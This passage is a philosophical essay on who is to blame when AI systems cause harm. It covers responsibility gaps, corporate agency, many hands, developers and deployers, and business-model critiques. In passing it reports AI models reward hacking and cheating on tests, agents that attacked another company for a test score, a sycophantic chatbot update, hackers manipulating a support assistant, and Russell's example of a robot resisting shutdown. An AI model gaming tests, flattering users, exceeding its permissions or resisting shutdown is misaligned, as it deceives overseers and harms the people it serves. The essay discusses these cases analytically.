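If a pharmacist built, tested and ran a chatbot entirely on her own, a line from a song could still make it give a disastrous answer. Whether she was to blame would depend on how much care she had taken, and if she had taken enough, there would be no colleagues who might be to blame instead. Harm that nobody is to blame for is therefore a different problem from harm where blame is hard to trace among many people, even if companies often talk as if nobody is to blame when the blame is only hard to trace.

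### Too many people responsible

Contrary to Matthias, Kiener concludes that AI leaves too many people responsible, but he uses "responsible" differently, to mean answerable, as Duff's blameless visitor was for the broken vase. In his view, people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is driving carefully hits and kills a child through bad luck. He isn't to blame, but he can't call it bad luck and leave. The parents are entitled to hear from him what happened and that he had been careful. If he refused, he would be treating their child's death as nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the same is true of everyone who helps to build, test, approve and operate an AI system that harms someone. In the case of the tablets, the man could demand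 an answer from the developer's engineers, the testers and the managers who chose the chatbot.

Nobody can question hundreds of people, but picking out a few seems arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone suitable could volunteer to take responsibility, so that others could hold that person answerable without being arbitrary. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose something similar in reply to Sparrow, a "blank check" by which a person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because that person would have agreed to it. It would also give them a strong reason to ask how well the robot works. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make anyone guilty, just as an innocent man who confesses to protect his brother is still innocent.

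*Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends choosing whom to hold responsible by prior control and expected personal benefit. In the pharmacy case, this would be the chain and the developer, since both chose to offer the chatbot and expected to profit from it. That is a sensible way to decide who should explain and pay, but a poor way to decide who is guilty, because profiting from a reasonable risk is not in itself wrong.

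### Two assassins

Much of this argument depends on the idea that each harm comes with a fixed amount of blame, which people have to share out. Kiener rejects this with the example of two assassins who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither assassin can claim to be only half guilty because the other also fired. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie", and that being fully responsible doesn't mean being solely responsible.

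The case is less clear if both bullets were needed. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that each assassin is then responsible in proportion to his contribution. Kiener accepts that the size of a contribution may matter, but denies that each assassin is responsible for only part of the death, because a death has no parts. With compensation, by contrast, a court can fix the victim's loss at a certain sum, and once one defendant has paid it in full, the family can't collect it again from the other. People who think blame works the same way may suppose that a company can reduce its share of the blame by finding more culprits.

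If a harm doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame, there can also be less blame than people expect, even when the harm is terrible. Blame depends on what people did, knew and could have done. Two assassins who together kill one person are both murderers, while lightning can kill ten people without anyone being to blame.

### What defenders of the gap can reply

Defenders of the gap can reply that Kiener shows who is answerable, not who is to blame. The lorry driver is meant to be blameless, and so are the engineers in Kiener's own examples. Even if a hundred people owe the injured man an explanation, perhaps none of them wronged him. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility anyone bears according to the leading theories and how much someone should bear according to robust intuitions. On that definition, the gap could remain however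 many people are answerable.

Their best argument compares the chatbot with the person it replaced. If a pharmacist had told the man to take a week's tablets at once, she would almost certainly have been to blame. The case differs from lightning because the chain put a machine in her place, and now nobody is to blame for the same advice with the same result. If companies do this throughout the economy, many things that used to be wrongs will become accidents because of the companies' own choices.

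Kiener responds by asking what blame would add once people reliably explain themselves. He allows for blame when an inquiry finds fault, so his question is about cases in which it finds none. In those cases, he seems right that nothing is missing. The intuition that somebody must bear more responsibility appears to come from the size of the harm, or from imagining a pharmacist who wasn't there. Danaher makes a similar point when he acknowledges that a strict believer in deserved punishment needn't see a gap, since nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it.

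The comparison with the pharmacist does show that replacing her needs a good justification. Suppose the chain's pharmacists used to make ten careless mistakes this serious each year, and the chatbot makes one that is nobody's fault. Customers are better off, although the one victim has nobody to blame. If the chatbot made twenty such mistakes a year, customers would be worse off, but the chain would be to blame for using it. Replacing people with machines therefore does not let a company escape blame, provided that others judge that decision as strictly as they would have judged the people.

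The philosopher Peter Königs similarly holds that autonomous robots do create responsibility gaps but that these needn't be a problem. Champagne (2025), in *'Responsibility' plus 'Gap' equals 'Problem'*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mainly a dispute about words. If "gap" means that needed responsibility is missing, Champagne is right by definition, but someone still has to show that the responsibility was needed. If it means only that blame seems fitting and nobody meets the conditions for it, the gap may be harmless, because blame can seem fitting when it isn't.

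Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some gaps are welcome. He gives the example of doctors who had to decide which Covid-19 patients got ventilators. Such choices can leave a moral stain on whoever makes them, and handing them to a machine might spare the doctors. Matthias disagrees. He told The Irish Times, in *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI*, that letting an AI decide is worse than rolling dice, because dice are random, whereas an AI's choices reflect the values of the country that produced it. Someone would also still have to choose the machine and its priorities, so the hard choice might only move from doctors to people whom patients never meet.

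### What Matthias thinks now

In the same interview, almost two decades after his original paper, Matthias said the gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss". But he had become more convinced that "AI is not our main problem". He complained that Apple could fight over €13 billion in tax while governments harass ordinary people about a few hundred euros. He also said the chemical company BASF and others had held off regulation of long-lasting pollutants, whereas he would get a fine if his car leaked a few drops of oil. He now thinks society has to restore accountability in general, including for industry lobbies, politicians, the rich and multinationals such as Apple and Google.

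His examples are not responsibility gaps in the sense of his 2004 paper. A company that disputes its taxes or lobbies against a regulation does so deliberately, with the control and knowledge that blame requires. If it has done wrong and faces no consequences, that is because nobody has been able or willing to hold it to account. A better theory of responsibility for learning machines would not change that. The same goes for a pharmacy chain that leaves out a cheap filter and then says that nobody could have predicted the answer. The chain is to blame, but that will do the injured man little good unless somebody can make it produce its records.

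## Whether a company can be blamed, and which people in it

People do everything that a company does. When a pharmacy chain looks for its records, a clerk has to find them, and usually a manager has to tell her to. So "the chain is to blame" may just be a short way of blaming some of those people. Or the chain may deserve blame as an organisation, in addition to anyone who works there. Which of these is true matters most when the people who made a decision have since left, or when nobody at the company seems to have done anything very bad.

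### How a vote becomes a company's decision

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can act intentionally because it has an internal decision structure. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes this structure as an organisational chart and a set of decision-making rules, which together turn what many individuals want and do into one corporate decision. French's example was Gulf Oil joining a cartel of uranium producers. The executives who voted to join may have had various private reasons. But they had the authority to decide and followed the company's procedure, so their votes also counted as Gulf Oil's decision, and Gulf Oil could have its own reasons for it.

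A crowd has no such structure. If shoppers push towards a bargain and someone falls, one can blame each shopper who pushed, but the crowd itself did not decide to push. A company's structure also explains why blaming the company is different from blaming everyone who works there. Blaming the pharmacy chain does not mean blaming its cleaners, who had no part in the decision to launch the chatbot.

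The theory is weak where it relies on the chart, because staff often make decisions in ways that no chart shows. Suppose the chain's written policy requires a pharmacist to test all medical software, but everyone knows that the head of sales approves products without testing. If only the written rules count, the chain can blame every untested launch on an employee who broke them. It seems better to count the rules that people actually follow, which would make the untested launches the chain's own practice.

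### Three directors and a model

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and can act on its judgement. A company with a working board seems to meet these conditions. The obvious objection is that the company's judgement is only what most of the directors think. List and Pettit answer this objection with a voting paradox.

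Suppose three directors of an AI company must decide whether to release a new model. They agree that the company should release it if and only if the safety tests are adequate and the company needs the release to survive.

| Director | Are the tests adequate? | Does the company need the release? | So should it release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baker | Yes | No | No |
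| Clarke | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think the tests are adequate, and two think the company needs the release, yet two oppose releasing the model. Each director's views are consistent, but a company that adopted the majority's view on every question would contradict itself.

The board could vote on the two reasons and do whatever the results imply. It would then release the model, although Baker and Clarke both think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the release, and hold the model back without a reason that most directors accept. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting rule will sometimes fail to produce a complete and consistent set of judgements if it allows directors any consistent set of opinions, counts their votes equally and treats all questions alike.

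To be consistent, a company must sometimes hold a view that most of its directors reject. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that a suitably organised group can be responsible for what it does, and that this responsibility does not reduce to its members' responsibility.

The paradox supports that conclusion less than it may seem to. Suppose the board votes on the reasons, releases the model, and people get hurt because the tests missed a fault. Baker and Clarke can both truthfully say they were against the release. But Baker, like Adams, voted that the tests were adequate, and each of them is to blame for that vote if they hadn't read the results. Clarke correctly voted that the tests were inadequate, but was outvoted. The company reached a conclusion that most of its directors rejected, but that doesn't make it guilty of something for which none of them is to blame.

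Pettit gives a real case that looks more like that. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company that ran it, but no court convicted anyone. Pettit thinks organisations regularly leave a shortfall of this sort, because individuals may be blamelessly ignorant of how their actions will combine with everyone else's. The ferry is a doubtful example, though. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut, and managers had ridiculed the idea. Those managers look blameworthy, even though no court convicted them.

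### The objection that only people act

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has argued since 1983 that companies are not morally responsible for anything they do. He thinks that someone is responsible for an act only if they both intend it and carry it out. When a company acts, individual people form the intention and do the work. A critic of French in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* accepts that companies influence what their staff intend, but holds that the actions always originate in the staff.

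Velasquez also worries that punishing a company hurts employees, customers and shareholders who did nothing wrong, while the individuals who did wrong may never face a penalty. That is a good reason to be careful with fines, but it doesn't show that companies are innocent.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, add a dilemma. If some of the people who brought about a company's bad act are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, because it can act only through its members and had no way to refuse them. Bhargava and Velasquez compare the company to a man whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he can't help committing a crime. If none of the people are to blame, it doesn't follow that the company is, because there may be nobody to blame.

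Bhargava and Velasquez are right that finding too few guilty individuals is not evidence that the company is guilty. Their comparison with the neuroscientist is less convincing. He is an outsider who interferes with the man's decision, whereas a company makes its decisions through directors voting under its rules. We would not excuse the man because his own brain produced his decision. Bhargava and Velasquez could answer that directors, unlike brain cells, have plans of their own. That is true, but it doesn't settle the question. Philosophers still disagree about whether group agents exist. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's account with one drawn from the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals coordinate their intentions.

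Whether the company itself is to blame, or only people in it, matters little for recent harm. Velasquez can say that OpenAI is to blame for the July break-in, provided he means that people there are. The question matters more as time passes. Suppose that fifteen years from now the pharmacy chain has entirely new managers, and the woman with the bleeding stomach asks it to admit that it wronged her. It can truthfully do so only if the chain itself did wrong. If only the former managers did, the new ones can pay her and say they are sorry that it happened, but they have no wrongdoing of their own to admit.

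### Denying agency to models but not to companies

Critics of AI companies often insist that a model can't know or decide anything, and then say that the company knew and decided. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (2020) avoids this difficulty by treating neither as a moral agent. On its account, AI does not understand what it does, and a company is a group of moral agents rather than a moral agent itself.

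Anyone who argues that companies are agents in their own right but AI models are not needs a reason that doesn't also exclude companies. Models have no brain, but neither do companies. Requiring feelings would exclude companies too, unless the feelings of their staff count. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) includes a demanding set of conditions for companies to be full moral agents, which are that they can act freely, recognise moral considerations and perhaps feel guilt and indignation. A chatbot may well not meet these conditions, but it isn't clear that a company such as a supermarket does either.

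*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) uses a less demanding test, under which organised groups and AI systems both count as agents that pursue goals. Anyone who accepts that test for companies has to accept it for models too.

Bhargava and Velasquez think we can't use companies to judge whether AI can be responsible, because a company consists of people and acts through them, and an AI system does not. They imagine a racist programmer who builds software that approves mortgages. The software would not change if he later gave up his racist beliefs, whereas a racist company would change if everyone in it gave up theirs.

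This contrast is too sharp. The software goes on approving mortgages only while people at a bank keep it running and pay out the money, and they could switch it off if they understood what it was doing and objected. A company's rules can also stay in force after no one there holds the beliefs behind them. A bank might go on demanding ten years at the same address long after the last manager who wanted to keep out immigrants has retired.

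Still, the people in a company are a good reason to treat companies and models differently when assigning blame. A complaint to a company can reach someone who understands why the harm was wrong, feels ashamed of it and has the authority to change things. People disagree about whether there is anyone to reach in a model. So it is consistent to blame companies and not models, but it is much harder to justify saying that companies literally have goals and that models can't.

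### Many hands

If a company is to blame, some of the people in it usually are too, but they are hard to identify when many people contributed to the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. He argued against simply blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what that person knew and could have done. It also encourages leaders to announce that they take full responsibility, which Thompson thought had become a ritual with few consequences for them. He also argued against blaming only the organisation as a whole, because that lets people avoid asking who did what.

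Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He did not accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse. This seems right, because otherwise two assassins who fire at the same moment would both be excused, since each could say that the victim would have died anyway.

In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, with the Therac-25 radiation machine as her main example. She argued that the people closest to an accident often had little to do with the decisions that made it likely. One programmer may have written the machine's faulty code, but other people decided to reuse old software and to rely on it in place of mechanical safety locks. Nissenbaum also criticized software companies for claiming ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for what the programs did.

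When an AI agent does harm, the chain of causes is longer and takes more work to follow, but it may still lead back to the same few people. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) lists as causes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text that the model generates, and whatever comes back from tools, sensors and other agents. Of these, the tools and sensors make no decisions that anyone could blame them for.

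### What each of them controls

Executives decide when to release a model, how much to spend on testing it and whether anyone has the authority to stop the launch. They also largely control what they hear. If staff lose their projects for reporting bad news, staff will stop reporting it, and an executive who let this happen can't plead ignorance. At OpenAI, some of what staff had seen never reached the leaders who handled the July server failure. How far that excuses them depends on why the information didn't reach them. A single lapse in a sensible reporting system is a fairly good excuse, but having no rule about who should report such a thing is a bad one.

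Researchers control what training rewards and what tests measure. A researcher whose scoring method unexpectedly teaches a model to cheat may be blameless the first time. If she then leaves the cheating out of the results she reports to her managers, she is to blame, but they may not be.

Safety staff often know the most about a danger but have little power over it. The developer's engineer in the pharmacy case could measure the error rate but couldn't stop the sale. She is not to blame for a repair that her manager postponed, but she would be to blame if she had rounded the error rate down to keep the launch on schedule, or approved a test that she knew couldn't find the problem. A safety team that is always overruled can also do harm by existing, because customers may trust a product more when its developer has a safety team.

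Investors differ too much in their control over a company to be blamed as a group. A venture capitalist with a seat on the board who makes the next payment depend on an early release may be as blameworthy as any executive. A nurse whose pension fund owns a few of the shares has no control over the company and probably doesn't know about the investment.

Pettit argues that holding a whole company responsible gives its shareholders a reason to put checks on the board. The business ethicist John Hasnas, whom Bhargava and Velasquez quote in reply, accepts that collective punishment works but objects that it is unjust. His objection has force for a cleaner who loses her job because of a fine, but less for shareholders, who would have kept the profits if the company's gamble had succeeded. A fine can also shrink a nurse's pension without anyone thinking she did wrong.

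### Staying, objecting and leaving

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, argued that the cold might stop the rubber seals from working. One executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company approved the launch, and seven astronauts died. The engineers' objection greatly reduced any blame they might have had, but it made the managers more blameworthy because they had just heard in detail what could go wrong.

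An objection only does this if it is specific and reaches somebody who can act on it. Grumbling to colleagues doesn't count for much. The pharmacist who forwarded two bad answers to head office did what one could reasonably expect at that stage. If a tenth bad answer appeared and head office still hadn't replied, one might expect her to go to the regulator. How much she would have to risk is harder to say. A junior employee with children and no savings has a better excuse for keeping quiet than a famous researcher who could easily find another job, and both have less of an excuse the more people are in danger.

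Some who stay believe that they do more good inside. Bernard Williams described a choice like this in 1973. George, an out-of-work chemist who abhors chemical weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a keener man will take the job and do it faster. People who work on safety at AI companies can reason the same way, and sometimes they must be right. But the argument is suspiciously convenient for anyone with a large salary, and it supports staying only for someone who slows the work down or makes it safer. A fair test is whether she can name a decision that went differently because she was there. If she can't after several years, the argument was probably an excuse.

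Having a good reason to stay at a company also doesn't excuse everything an employee does there. If she stays to press for better testing but spends her days making a dangerous chatbot sound more reassuring, she is responsible for that work.

Leaving doesn't undo earlier work either. An engineer who trains a defective model and resigns on the morning of the launch has still trained it. But leaving can end her contribution and, if she explains why she left, warn other people. When Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, so the company's directors and customers heard the complaint from someone in a position to know. A quiet resignation warns no one, and may remove the one person who would have objected next time.

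Companies can make employees less likely to warn about harm. Until 2024 OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. An employee who kept silent under such an agreement has a partial excuse, but the executives who approved it can hardly defend themselves by saying that nobody warned them.

### Developer and deployer

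Blame also has to be divided between companies. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 cases in the public AI Incident Database. In almost 45 per cent, one organisation had both developed and deployed the system. In 9.4 per cent, most of them involving deepfakes, neither the developer nor the deployer was known. In the rest, the developer and deployer were different, or only one of them was known. The database draws mainly on English-language news reports, so these proportions may not hold for AI harm in general.

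When two companies are involved, each can blame the other. Richards and colleagues describe an algorithm for detecting sepsis that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson for the developer said customers could tailor the algorithm to their own practice. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of running articles under invented authors' names, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote everything.

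Both replies have some merit. A hospital that can adjust an alarm should notice when it keeps going off for no reason. But the developer had advertised the accuracy, and a hospital that can adjust a product may not know that it needs adjusting. Relying on a supplier's assurance is reasonable when checking is hard, as it would be for a restaurant buying flour, but less so when checking is easy, as it is for a magazine that can phone its authors.

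A fair division of blame would depend on what each company could foresee and what it could change. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about foresight. It compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies listed on American stock exchanges had reported to investors. It distinguishes deployers from "providers", which put a system on the market under their own name, whether or not they trained the model inside it. Companies that had only provided the system had already mentioned that kind of risk in their filings in 58 per cent of incidents, compared with 38 per cent for companies that had both provided and deployed it and 24 per cent for those that had only deployed it.

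A warning to investors is good evidence that a company could foresee a kind of harm. In August 2018, Microsoft told investors that datasets "may be insufficient or contain biased information". That November, according to the incident records, a researcher reported that Microsoft's software for reading emotions in faces rated black basketball players as more negative than white ones. Microsoft may not have known about this fault, but it couldn't claim that biased software was unforeseeable.

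The lack of a warning proves much less. American rules require companies to report only what would matter to an investor, and one accident may not matter to investors in a very large company. Amazon's filings had mentioned the relevant risk for only 8 of its 150 incidents, but this is little evidence that its engineers didn't know robots can malfunction. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that deployers may rely on general warnings about defective products. Such warnings can miss risks specific to AI, such as the possibility that the provider will change the system without telling its users.

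Companies were even less forthcoming afterwards, reporting fewer than 2 per cent of the 1,901 incidents themselves. In April 2026 hackers got Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of Instagram accounts. In its next quarterly filing, Meta reworded its warning about AI agents but did not acknowledge that what it warned of had happened. Meta had built and deployed the assistant itself, so it had no supplier to blame, and it still owed its users an explanation.

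The developer controls the training, tests and documentation, and chooses its customers. The deployer chooses the task, writes its own instructions for the system and decides what the system may do without approval. DeBardeleben says precautions should increase with the authority an organisation grants the system, so one that only summarises records needs far fewer than one that can alter them.

Suppose two pharmacy chains rent the same model, with its one-in-fifty error rate. One uses it to give opening hours and passes every question about medicines to a pharmacist. The other lets it answer those questions and change people's repeat prescriptions. The developer has been equally careless with both, but only the second chain's own decisions have put patients in danger. If the developer then replaces the model with a worse one without telling anyone, its share of the fault grows, because the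 chain tested only the old model. A chain that had agreed to automatic updates and never tested again would still have to justify that.

A contract between a developer and a company that uses its AI can settle who pays for harm, but not who did wrong. If a developer gets a small chain to accept all the risk in a clause buried in the contract, the developer still knows as much about the error rate as it did before. List has proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if it is designed to be moral or someone has agreed in advance to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that such an agreement can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

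Richards and colleagues found no sign that companies were more forthcoming when a single company did everything and it was obvious whom to ask. Such cases made up 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a recorded response. This evidence is weak, because only 48 incidents had responses and many of the responses came from victims or politicians, but it suggests that knowing whom to blame is not enough to get an answer.

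### The worker closest to the failure

While companies argue with each other, people often blame someone with much less power than either company. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame for an accident and protects the technological system, despite having had limited control over how it behaved.

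One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off. A pilot pulled the nose up, the wings lost lift, and the crew never worked out what was happening. The stall warning cut out at very low measured speeds, so at one point it stopped while he was making the stall worse and came back when he lowered the nose. Much of the press coverage focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish drew attention to the automation, which had left crews with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

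The pilots did make mistakes, and being in a moral crumple zone doesn't make anyone innocent. But the blame is out of proportion to the control the person had, and it tends to end the inquiry. If people put the accident down to incompetent pilots, they see no need to ask about the sensors, the warning or the training.

AI makes it easy to create such jobs. Suppose that after the warfarin case the pharmacy chain appoints a pharmacist to approve every answer before a customer sees it. The chatbot produces 3,000 answers in an eight-hour day, so she has less than ten seconds for each. When a dangerous one gets through, the chain can truthfully say that a qualified human approved it. UnitedHealth's defence of nH Predict also relies on human reviewers, and the strength of that defence depends on how long they had, what they could see and what happened to those who often disagreed with the software.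 A reviewer who lacks the time to check an answer or the authority to stop it adds very little safety, even if her approval helps her employer avoid blame.

The worker may not know that an AI system is involved. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical errands, and warns that an agent could divide a crime into tasks that each look harmless. A courier who delivers a parcel for such an agent may be the only person the police can find. Krook would make the courier's liability depend largely on what he knew, but also proposes holding couriers strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. The effect of this rule would depend on how courts interpret "common knowledge". A man who is offered ten times the usual fee to carry an unmarked package across a border has reason to suspect a crime. But if courts extended the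 phrase to cover anyone who accepts an ordinary job through an app, the courier would be liable for a plan he never saw, while the people who built the agent and set it to work might be hard to trace.

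## Blaming the business model and the race between companies

The pharmacy chain could have hired more people to check its chatbot's 3,000 answers a day, but that would have cost money, and a competitor with fewer checkers could have charged less. Some critics therefore think the blame should extend beyond the chain and the developer to the way investors finance AI and companies sell it. In their view, companies will do similar harm, whoever runs them, until these practices change, though the critics disagree about what is wrong with them.

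### Jobs, data and computing power

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2021 that most fears about AI are "best understood as fears about capitalism". The blog post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* reprints the passage, in which he says people would fear a new technology much less if the whole world were like Denmark, with universal health care, child care and perhaps a basic income. He thinks people are afraid that companies will use the technology to cut costs by laying them off. Chiang has since explained that he objects to rich people having power over people who work, not to selling things.

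This kind of harm can happen even when the technology works. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for plaintiffs in several cases against AI companies, uses Winner's example of the mechanical tomato harvester, which worked very well but which only large growers could afford. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared. The machine may not account for all of this, since growers also lost much of their cheap labour when a programme for Mexican farm workers ended in 1964. A welfare state like Denmark's would have made losing one of these jobs much less of a disaster, though it would not have saved them.

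In a 2023 essay for The New Yorker, Chiang compared AI to the consulting firm McKinsey, which managers can hire so they can say they were only following expert advice. According to an extract in *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?* (2023), companies already evade responsibility by blaming "the algorithm", although they commissioned it. In another extract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), Chiang imagines an AI that obeys perfectly and keeps checking that it has understood its instructions. Chiang thinks it could still do great harm because of what companies would ask it to do. A developer whose AI refused such requests would lose business, since most companies would prefer an AI that put shareholders first.

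The evidence for that last prediction is mixed so far. Grok's "spicy mode" fits it. But Anthropic advertises its concern for safety, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes the company as winning the commercial race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Many customers will evidently pay for an AI with some principles, or at least for one from a company that talks about principles.

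Shoshana Zuboff, a former professor at Harvard Business School, blames a narrower business model in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Companies such as Google collect more data about people than they need to run their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. Predictions are worth more when they come true, so the companies also have a reason to influence behaviour. Hafermalz's *Book Review* emphasises the first step, the lengths to which companies go to corner the supply of data. Zuboff's example of the last step is a 2012 experiment in which Facebook secretly changed what nearly 700,000 people saw. Facebook was willing to manipulate its users' moods, but the effect in this experiment was small. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts wrote less cheerfully themselves, by about one word in a thousand.

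The writer Evgeny Morozov objects that Zuboff says too much about surveillance and too little about capitalism. In *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), he treats data collection as one more way for companies to make the profits that competition forces them to seek. If he is right, a ban on targeted advertising would only lead them to seek those profits in another way.

Chatbots are a reasonable test of this dispute because ChatGPT earned its money mainly from subscriptions for years, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in it only in early 2026. A company that sells subscriptions also wants its customers to come back. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT flatter people, even about bad ideas. The company traced the fault partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Advertisers played no part in this, which supports Morozov.

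The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, is more concerned with who owns the computers. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) argues that since about 2012 developers have improved their models largely by using more data and computing power. A few companies own most of both and can hire the best researchers, so they decide what gets built. The institute thinks people should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. As evidence, it cites more than a decade of cases, in areas such as banking, hiring and criminal justice, where organisations used software on people who could neither refuse it nor challenge its decisions.

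Many of these people suffered real harm, but that doesn't show that concentration caused it. An insurer that wants to refuse more claims could buy the software from any of fifty small developers. The institute also wrote in 2025 that AI had no profitable uses and none in sight, but Anthropic's results have since made that claim out of date. The institute's argument doesn't depend on the claim, though, and profitable companies are likely to have more power than unprofitable ones.

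The journalist Karen Hao compares the companies to colonial empires in *Empire of AI* (2025). OpenAI needed enormous amounts of money and data because it decided to make its models ever larger. Much of the data was vile, and workers in Kenya earned at most a few dollars an hour for reading descriptions of violence and child abuse so that a filter could be trained to recognise such material. Some of the workers say this did them lasting psychological damage. This is among the most direct evidence of harm that these critics offer, but it is poor evidence that the business model left OpenAI no choice. TIME magazine, which broke the story in 2023, put the contracts at about $200,000 in total, and OpenAI could have paid several times as much without falling behind its competitors.

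These critics also disagree about whether there is too little competition or too much. The AI Now Institute complains that a few companies dominate the market. Karpf instead blames "an outright race to win market share", and Catalini similarly said that companies in a race have every incentive to neglect security. Both complaints can be right, because a few very large companies can compete fiercely. But breaking them up, the usual remedy for monopoly, might only add more companies to the race.

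### What would be dangerous under any owner

If a Danish pharmacy's chatbot gave a customer on warfarin the wrong answer about ibuprofen, she would bleed just as badly, even though the hospital would treat her without charge. Many safety researchers think the gravest dangers of AI would likewise remain under a different economic system. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that an AI far more capable than people, built by anything like present methods, would kill everyone, whether a company, a government or a charity built it.

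Like Alexander, they think the danger comes from training a model to succeed at tasks, not from the pursuit of profit. They add that developers can't reliably check what goals the model has come to pursue. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a simple example of how a harmless goal can become dangerous. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, no matter who wants the coffee, because it can't fetch the coffee when it is off.

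Chiang is "not very convinced" by such fears, according to the extract from his essay in *Link tags*. His doubt was reasonable in 2023, but OpenAI's agents have since attacked another company for a test score, with a persistence they acquired in training. A public laboratory that rewarded the same behaviour would presumably have got similar agents, just as a public library that trained a chatbot on readers' ratings might well get one that flatters them. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction goes far beyond this evidence, which does support the smaller claim that training can produce dangerous tendencies whoever pays for it.

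Organizations without shareholders can also be careless. The Soviet state owned the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and officials knew about a design flaw that they had not explained to the operators.

Even so, a developer's circumstances affect how much damage a dangerous tendency does. If the Financial Times report that Newport relayed is accurate, OpenAI adopted more aggressive training methods because it was racing Anthropic. A laboratory without competitors could have used gentler methods, or waited until its monitors were ready before restarting the tests in July. It would still have had to deal with models that cheat, but with more time to notice the cheating.

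### Harm that nobody intends

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could do enormous harm without a rogue model or anyone meaning harm. It starts by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Someone can buy a coffee because many people work to supply it, and she can afford it because somebody pays her to work too. In the United States, pay for labour has long been around 60 per cent of national output, and consumers' spending is about 70 per cent. If AI could do almost all work more cheaply, most people would lose the income they spend. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to care what its citizens thought.

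This can happen without anyone wanting it. Suppose one of three pharmacy chains insists on keeping its pharmacists. Its prices are higher, so it loses customers and closes. The managers of the other two were trying to keep their businesses alive, and the customers wanted cheaper medicine. Kulveit and colleagues expect that throughout society, those who resist this pressure will lose out to those who don't. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this, because the systems could be doing exactly what the companies had asked.

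This forecast assumes that AI will replace people at nearly everything and that governments won't stop it. Governments have reasons to try. Butterick points out that income and payroll taxes supplied 84 per cent of American federal revenue in 2023, so mass unemployment would be ruinous for the state too. Governments could remove the advantage of dismissing pharmacists by requiring every chain to keep one on duty. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that companies would use their growing wealth to shape such laws, and that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

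Butterick compares large effects that nobody planned to the Grand Canyon, which formed without any coordination between the river, the land and gravity. The comparison illustrates well how small causes add up, but people, unlike rivers, can be warned. Now that researchers have described the danger in print, a legislator or chief executive who could do something about it without giving up much will find it harder to claim ignorance later. Several people might end up to blame for harm that began as nobody's fault, because they saw it coming and did nothing.

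### Whether a structure can be blamed

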